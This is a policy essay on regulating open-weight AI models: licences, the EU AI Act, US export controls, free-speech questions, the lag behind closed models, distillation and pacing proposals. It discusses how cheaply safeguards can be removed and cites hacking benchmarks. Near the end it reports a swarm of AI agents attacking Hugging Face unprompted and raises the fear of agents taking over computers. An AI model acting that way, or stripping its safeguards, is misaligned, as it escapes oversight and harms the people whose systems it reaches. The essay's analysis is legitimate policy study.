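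Meta's terms prohibit military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite this case as evidence that developers often can't enforce such terms and conclude that the availability of the weights matters more than the legal restrictions on them.

Normally only the developer can sue over a breach of its licence. If someone uses Ergo to write a scam, the victim has no contract with the scammer and would have to rely on the law of fraud. To enforce the licence, the developer would need to identify the user, prove what they did on a private machine and, if they live abroad, win in a court that has power over them. Because it gave the model away, the developer would also struggle to show a financial loss. A court could declare that the user no longer has permission to run the model, but the user would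 still have the files.

Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because a computer calculates them rather than a person. If it doesn't, the licence may bind people only as a contract. Someone who got the weights from a stranger's torrent could then argue that they never agreed to its terms.

Developers have had some success against people who distribute weights, as Meta did with its copyright complaint about LLaMA. But that complaint concerned a script on a public website whose American owner had good reason to cooperate, and Meta didn't have to prove what anyone had done with the model. Licence conditions about money are probably the easiest to enforce. For example, a company large enough to need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro would struggle to hide that it was selling it.

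### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act depends less than a licence does on the developer's willingness to sue. It puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain that the rules cover providers outside the EU and models that people download.

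According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemptions, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, license anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, and not monetise it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice* reports that requiring payment for commercial use counts as monetisation, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably doesn't qualify.

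The exemption disappears entirely for models with "systemic risk", which usually means those above the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens of training. That is a normal amount for a large model, so Kimi probably exceeds the threshold.

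Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests. But the Commission's guidelines rule out the argument that safeguards keep a highly capable model from posing systemic risk. This is sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

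Some of the duties are hard to apply to open-weight models. Providers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but they can't see how people use it on their own computers. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this difficulty and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

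The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's original R1, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

A person who modifies a model can become a provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone who can't estimate the original figure can use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

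A third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $7 million, at $3 an hour for a processor that does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Anyone who spends that much on a modification is probably a well-funded company. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, such a company takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission. For less powerful models, the duties cover only the modification.

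Removing safeguards takes far less computing than the share of the original training that would make the attacker a provider. Even the unusually heavy fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 0.06% of the original training's computing, or one six-hundredth of that threshold. Abliteration needs even less. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous changes need the least computing.

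He is right about the test as the Commission applies it, but the gap may not be permanent. The one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change, and a regulator could argue that removing refusals from a very capable model significantly increases its systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

Even a lower threshold would not catch everyone. Under Article 3 of the Act, making a model available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supply is free. A hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model under a false name might fall outside that definition, and the Commission would have trouble finding them. It could more easily ask a platform to remove the upload.

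### What a recall would achieve

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The provider can refuse, but under Article 101 it can then face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

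Article 93 gives the Commission strong power over a hosted model. For an open-weight model, that power covers little more than the provider's own uploads and service, because it doesn't extend to the people who hold copies.

Article 3 defines recall for AI systems, meaning finished products that may contain a model, but not for models themselves. Recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applies to models, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies survived. The definition also refers to systems supplied to "deployers", which under the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

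A recall would probably still have considerable effect inside the EU. Banks and hospitals would be reluctant to keep using a model that the Commission had declared dangerous, and their insurers would presumably object. Large platforms would probably remove it. Outside the EU, the effect would depend on the provider. Moonshot could comply worldwide to protect its European business, or remove the model only for European users. A company in Brazil that already had the weights and served only Brazilians would have no duty under the Act to stop using them.

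California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down any models and derivatives they controlled, but not copies outside their control. A developer that had published weights could have complied by turning off its own machines. This would have been fairer to developers than a duty to shut down every copy, which they couldn't have met, but it would have offered no protection against the copies that other people held.

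### Export controls and published weights

US export controls can require a licence to send a technology abroad. They can also apply inside the country, because giving a foreign person access to controlled technology may count as an export. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) reads the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as allowing controls on commercial AI because the technology has both civilian and military uses, but adds that much AI software is open source, which complicates matters.

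The main complication is a long-standing exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations, which generally don't apply to technology or software that its owner has published without restricting further distribution. Requiring a licence to send someone a file would achieve little if they can download it themselves.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that directly controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies could not export these weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China. Elsewhere, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. But the rule exempted published weights, and the forum post *The Open Weight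 Paradox* quotes the relevant clause.

The rule exempted published weights, so a company could have broken it by storing secret weights in the wrong data centre, but not by publishing the same weights for the whole world. The rule was meant to stop rivals from obtaining weights that their owners wanted to keep secret, and it left the decision to publish with the owner. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

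The government next used export controls on a model in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the order was an unpublished letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The legal basis is disputed because users received answers from the models, not the weights. The government could argue that foreign rivals can extract a model's abilities by questioning it systematically. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replies that the regulations don't treat potential access as a release of technology. It compares a hosted model with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving compiled software to a foreign person inside the United States doesn't count as an export, even though someone could laboriously work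 out the original code from it.

The order stopped the service, whether or not the courts would have accepted that argument. It had no effect on GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released the next day for anyone to download. US government evaluators later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers lose control of the weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place that many users or developers must pass through and that a government can control.

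Amodei favours controls on advanced chips. He argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so blocking sales would also slow the training of models that US law can't reach. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so they are much easier to control than files. Smuggling is still a serious problem. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up.

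Chip controls could weaken or delay the next open-weight model. They could also make it harder for a foreign organisation to run thousands of agents on a model it already has. But they can't remove that model, and they will hardly affect someone who needs only one gaming graphics card.

Export controls may also reach the data that companies send to a model. National Law Review warns that American firms with export obligations can break the rules by how they use Chinese models. For example, a firm that sends controlled technical drawings to a server in China may have exported them. Running the open-weight version of the same model on its own server in the United States would normally avoid that problem.

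### Whether publishing weights is free speech

A government could try to act earlier by requiring developers to get a licence before they publish weights. In the United States, this would raise the question of whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers model weights.

The best-known precedent comes from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him release the source code or his paper about it. According to an article in Lawfare, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the code and the paper were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication.

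Opponents of SB 1047 argued that weights are similar to source code, so restricting their distribution would be censorship. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, several legal scholars who disagreed about the bill agreed that this objection was weak. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to understand the writer's method. But researchers do learn from weights, as the work on refusal directions showed, and some developers publish them partly for that reason. A court could accept that publishing weights has some value as speech and still allow restrictions because of what the weights can do.

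*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. US courts have generally required licensing systems that cover speech to provide clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. An unpublished letter like the one Anthropic received would do badly by those standards.

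Vagle's approach seems wise even if courts eventually decide that weights are not speech. A government that can block a release for vague reasons could use that power to favour one company or punish another. Clear criteria would also help developers know in advance which models need a licence. But court review takes time, and a court could suspend a refusal while it considers the case. If the developer published the weights during the suspension, a later ruling for the government would not get them back.

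The constitutional question mostly concerns publication. Using a model to commit fraud is still fraud, whether or not the weights count as speech.

### The proposal to bar US firms from Chinese models

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the administration also considered sanctions against Chinese developers it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP".

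Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restrictions, regards this mainly as a trade argument. It argues that if customers prefer a free model to an expensive American one, that is ordinary competition. It treats the accusation of distillation as more serious, but argues that a ban would punish American customers for what the Chinese developers allegedly did.

Amodei objected that a ban wouldn't help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, so on this point he was arguing against his company's commercial interest. (The chip controls and action against distillation that he supports would also help Anthropic.)

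His objection is persuasive for deliberate misuse. A criminal already willing to commit fraud won't stop because the model is banned too. A ban would make more sense against harms from the firms' own use, such as a hidden flaw in a model that writes a bank's software. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that the ordinary use of open models creates foreseeable risks, and that their developers should have to reduce them.

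Even honest firms might struggle to follow a ban. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on Alibaba's Qwen, according to National Law Review, so a company could buy an American product without realising it contains a Chinese model. The government would have to decide how much Chinese ancestry would bring a model under the ban, and fingerprinting methods can't yet reliably settle disputes about a model's origin when someone is trying to hide it.

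Employees may also ignore the rule. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that found 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey covered public generative AI tools, many of them hosted, and people would take a national ban more seriously than an office policy. But employees who run a small model on their own computers would be harder to catch than those who visit a website.

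The government does not appear to have adopted the ban by early November. On 4 November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

China's government may have more influence over future releases, because the companies that publish the models are in China. Over the summer, officials reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of model weights, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. By October, China had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that the government could stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. A ban could prevent Alibaba from publishing its next model, but people have already downloaded its Qwen models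 more than a billion times.

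## How long a deployment limit lasts when open models follow

Suppose a government wants to keep a new AI capability from the public for eighteen months so that software makers can fix flaws before criminals use AI to find them. Companies that host models can enforce this limit only until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model. How long the limit lasts therefore depends on the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model with a given capability and the first open-weight model that matches it.

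### A simple model of the delay

Let *D* be the number of months the government wants the limit to last and *L* the open-weight lag, both counted from the day the first closed model has the capability. Some users can't or won't switch to an open model, because they lack the hardware or their employer forbids it. They wait the full *D* months. Everyone else waits for *D* or *L*, whichever is shorter. If a share *s* of users can switch, the average delay is

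(1 − *s*) × *D* + *s* × min(*D*, *L*).

If the planned delay is 18 months, open models follow after 4 months, and 30% of users can switch to them, the average wait is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 4 = 13.8 months, though the most determined user waits only 4 months.

| Planned delay (*D*) | Lag (*L*) | Able to switch (*s*) | Average delay | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4 months | 30% | 13.8 months | 4 months |
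| 36 months | 4 months | 30% | 26.4 months | 4 months |
| 18 months | 7 months | 30% | 14.7 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 4 months | 60% | 9.6 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 30% | 3 months | 3 months |

Doubling the planned delay nearly doubles the average wait but doesn't change the shortest one. If the limit is meant to give office workers time to retrain, the average is a reasonable guide, because the effect on jobs comes from thousands of firms, many of which will obey the limit. If it is meant to prevent an attack that a few people could carry out, the shortest wait matters more, because those people have the strongest reason to switch to an open model. Removing that model's refusals adds a few days at most to their wait.

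The share *s* is a guess. It probably rises while the limit is in force, as companies start renting out access to the open model to people who can't run it themselves. A legal ban on using the open model would lower *s*, mostly among firms.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

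"Not significantly better" is a generous test for open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind when it was released.

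The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so it looks smallest just after an open release. This may partly explain why, according to Lambert (2026) in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, a new open model sets off a discussion every four to six months about how open models are closer to the frontier than ever.

For a limit on hacking ability, the lag in hacking matters more than the general lag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In AISI's longer tests, a model has to work its way through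 a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

AISI puts the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It adds that its setup probably underestimates these models slightly, because it didn't tune anything to improve their performance.

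Later measurements don't continue that decline. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models trailed by about seven months in a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. General measures give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in June. The newest figures are from 3 December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

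| Date | What the measurement covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
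| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

These figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't form a trend. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that day. Dborin didn't believe the forecast. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

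Averages also hide large differences between skills. Zhang notes that, according to its developer, Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026, so the lag for that skill was zero.

A single company's decision can also change the lag considerably. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, and no other open model had beaten Ergo, Raschka's figure would have been 177 days instead of 93.

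### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did not measure hacking, so the results are weak evidence against his estimate.

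AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. They found it well below the best American models but above GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and measured how far a model could get towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

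The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest models.

The two institutes call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on the Chrome test. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular reached a similar view with different tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of problems.

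One success in ten sounds unreliable, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.90.

Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Against a real company, though, repeated failures would give the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

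The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the difference in scores reflects a difference in ability. A criminal usually can't get an American model without its safeguards, so in practice they would choose between a hosted model with safeguards and Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has since released, as TechInformed confirms.

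### Matching a benchmark and matching in use

Relative to closed models, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. It therefore expects its four-month figure to understate the true lag. Amazon's comparison, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro won on a public coding benchmark but lost badly on private tasks, fits this explanation.

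Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The 18-point gap is compatible with a lag of only 93 days. The lag is how long ago the best closed model was at Kimi's level, while the gap is how far the best closed model is ahead now, so a sudden jump by closed models widens the gap without changing the lag.

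The lag before open models match a capability can be measured only once they have matched it, so anyone planning a deployment limit on a capability that open models still lack has to forecast the lag. AISI warns against using its own result to make that forecast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI says the earlier lags don't predict whether open models will repeat them.

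Open models probably take longer to catch up on long tasks than on short ones. For the same model, AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks, though it treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025 but that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

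But an open model can do harm well before it matches the frontier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A deployment limit should allow this kind of repair during the lag, which AISI calls "preparation time" for defenders. In October, however, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks for six releases of Firefox from fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. Building them from fixes was much easier than finding the flaws from scratch, because each fix shows where the flaw is. Defenders therefore need to deliver their repairs, not just write them, before the lag ends.

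### If only the frontier slows

So far *L* has been a fixed number, but a policy that slows the frontier also changes *L*. Suppose closed and open models both improve by 14 index points a year, which is close to the recent pace on Epoch's index: the best closed score rose from 150.0 to 159.4 between August 2025 and April 2026. A lag of 4 months then corresponds to a gap of

14 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.7 points.

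Now suppose the leading companies agree to slow down to 7 points a year and the developers of open models don't. The gap shrinks by 7 points a year, so it closes in about 8 months.

| Months after the slowdown | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The lag in months stays the same for the first four months, because open models are still catching up with closed models released at the old pace, before the slowdown. It falls quickly once they reach the models released during the slowdown. Anyone who tracked only the lag in months would conclude halfway through that the slowdown was having no side effects, although half the gap in points had already closed.

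The estimate of 8 months is probably too low because it assumes a gap of 4.7 points. Epoch AI measured the gap directly at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The two figures differ partly because the 4.7 points are based on the four-month lag from the generous test. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months, much closer to the six-month lag from the stricter test. With a gap of 8 points, open models would catch up after about 14 months, or 12 to 19 months across the confidence interval.

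### What followers learn from the leaders

The calculation assumes that open-model developers can keep up their pace when the leaders slow down. They may not be able to, because some of that pace comes from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might be staying close: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' models.

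The essay finds little reason to think that the poorer companies invent faster, since testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. But several developers copied OpenAI within months of its release of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and some used several times less computing power. Copying still takes time even when the method is known, because a new training run might last three months. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially if the followers publish everything.

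Training on the leaders' outputs, or distillation, helps the followers more. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, and according to the essay, MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The essay's guess is that distillation can cut the computing needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not by the full factor of ten.

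In the same experiment with R1, smaller distilled models performed worse, which is one of the limits of distillation. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on benchmarks but less well on other tasks. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs a lot of its own trial and error, which a developer can't get from someone else's transcripts.

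If followers depend on the leaders' outputs, withholding a model should slow them down. Take the 8-point gap again, with the frontier improving by 7 points a year:

| Followers' pace after the slowdown | Time until they draw level |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | About 14 months |
| 10 points a year | 32 months |
| 7 points a year | Never |

A slowdown of less than a third would more than double the time followers take to catch up. Nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be. It presumably depends on how strictly the company withholds the model, because if the public can ask the model questions, its answers can be used as training data even when the company restricts what people may use it for.

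Most public claims about which companies distilled which models come from parties with a stake in the matter. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic sells Claude, the US government is competing with China, and the Chinese companies have reputations and market access to protect.

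In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei claimed that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it, which is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's guess. Anthropic's *2028* argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would be several times today's measured lags, and it is Anthropic's own projection, made in support of policies the company wants.

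The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at attacks. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking. If so, withholding one capability lengthens the lag for that capability even while the rest of the model is on sale. AISI and CAISI didn't test this explanation, however, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. GLM-5.2 also fits the explanation poorly, since it was only about as far behind on AISI's short hacking tasks as it was in general.

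By late 2026, several things seemed to be lengthening the lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. It estimates that the lag of Chinese models, previously three to six months, could grow to nine. In the delay model, a nine-month lag would raise the average delay from 13.8 to 15.3 months, and the most determined user's wait from 4 to 9 months.

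### Capability that builds up behind a limit

A company under a deployment limit can still train better models and keep them to itself. If companies keep improving their models by 14 points a year while the public has only the models available when the limit began, the best unreleased model will be 21 points ahead of those after 18 months. Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so this gap would be more than two and a half times that difference.

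Open models would catch up with what the public is allowed to use long before that. Starting 8 points behind and improving at the same 14 points a year, they would draw level after about seven months. For the remaining eleven months, the best model available to the public would be open-weight, and companies obeying the limit would lose business to it while keeping better models on their own servers. Those companies would have a strong reason to ask for the limit to end early.

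The companies would also keep using those models themselves. Epoch AI expects leading companies to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead over open-model developers. That would lengthen *L*, but also make the stock of unreleased capability grow faster.

A company could release that stock in a day by publishing its weights, or an employee could leak them, as someone leaked LLaMA in 2023. If this happened twelve months into the limit, the released model would be 14 points above the level at the start of the limit, while the best open-weight model would be only 6 points above it. Everyone with enough hardware would gain 8 points at once, and the last six months of the limit would do nothing to restrict them. Defenders outside the companies would have had no chance to work with the model first, unless the limit had made an exception for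 them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A thief might not publish the weights. An intelligence service would probably keep them to itself, which would leave the public limit intact but give one government the capability without restrictions.

Even a small risk of a leak adds up. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per month of losing its weights. The chance that a particular company suffers a leak at some point in 18 months is

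1 − 0.99<sup>18</sup> ≈ 17%.

If five such companies face independent risks, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 60%. The 1% is invented, and good security could make it much smaller. But companies would need to keep improving their security during the limit, because each month of training makes the weights more valuable to steal.

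## Pacing proposals compared by the point at which they act

Besides limiting deployment, a government could act earlier by limiting training or publication, or it could limit what agents may do without approval. The table compares these four points of control.

| Limit on | Who must comply | What an inspector can see | What one defector undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers and the owners of large clusters | From outside, chips and electricity; from inside, the training run | The defector gets a stronger model, which nobody else has yet |
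| Publishing weights | Every developer with a sufficiently capable model | Any public release, but only after it happens | The limit on that capability, permanently, for everyone with the hardware |
| Hosted deployment | Every company that sells access | The products on sale and, from inside, accounts and filters | The limit for the defector's customers, until someone stops the service |
| Autonomy | Whoever runs the agent software | A provider's logs, but almost nothing on private machines | The limit on the defector's own agents |

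If a company trains a forbidden model, regulators can still block its release or shut down the hosted service, but they can't take back published weights. One person who ignores an autonomy limit does little to weaken it for everyone else, but many people could ignore it unnoticed.

Training is less visible than the table might suggest. Outsiders can estimate the size of a cluster, but they can't tell how its owner is using it. Anthropic says it postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in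 a share prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

### Where the current proposals act

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not specify the point at which controls should act.

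They addressed the government because companies struggle to slow down alone. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. A company that slows down while its rivals continue loses customers and may not make the industry any safer.

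In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but he didn't propose halting training.

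The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors do, so they could check whether a company was keeping its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give this access, but thezvi reports that it has fallen short of what they promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. METR has since reported that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing almost twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

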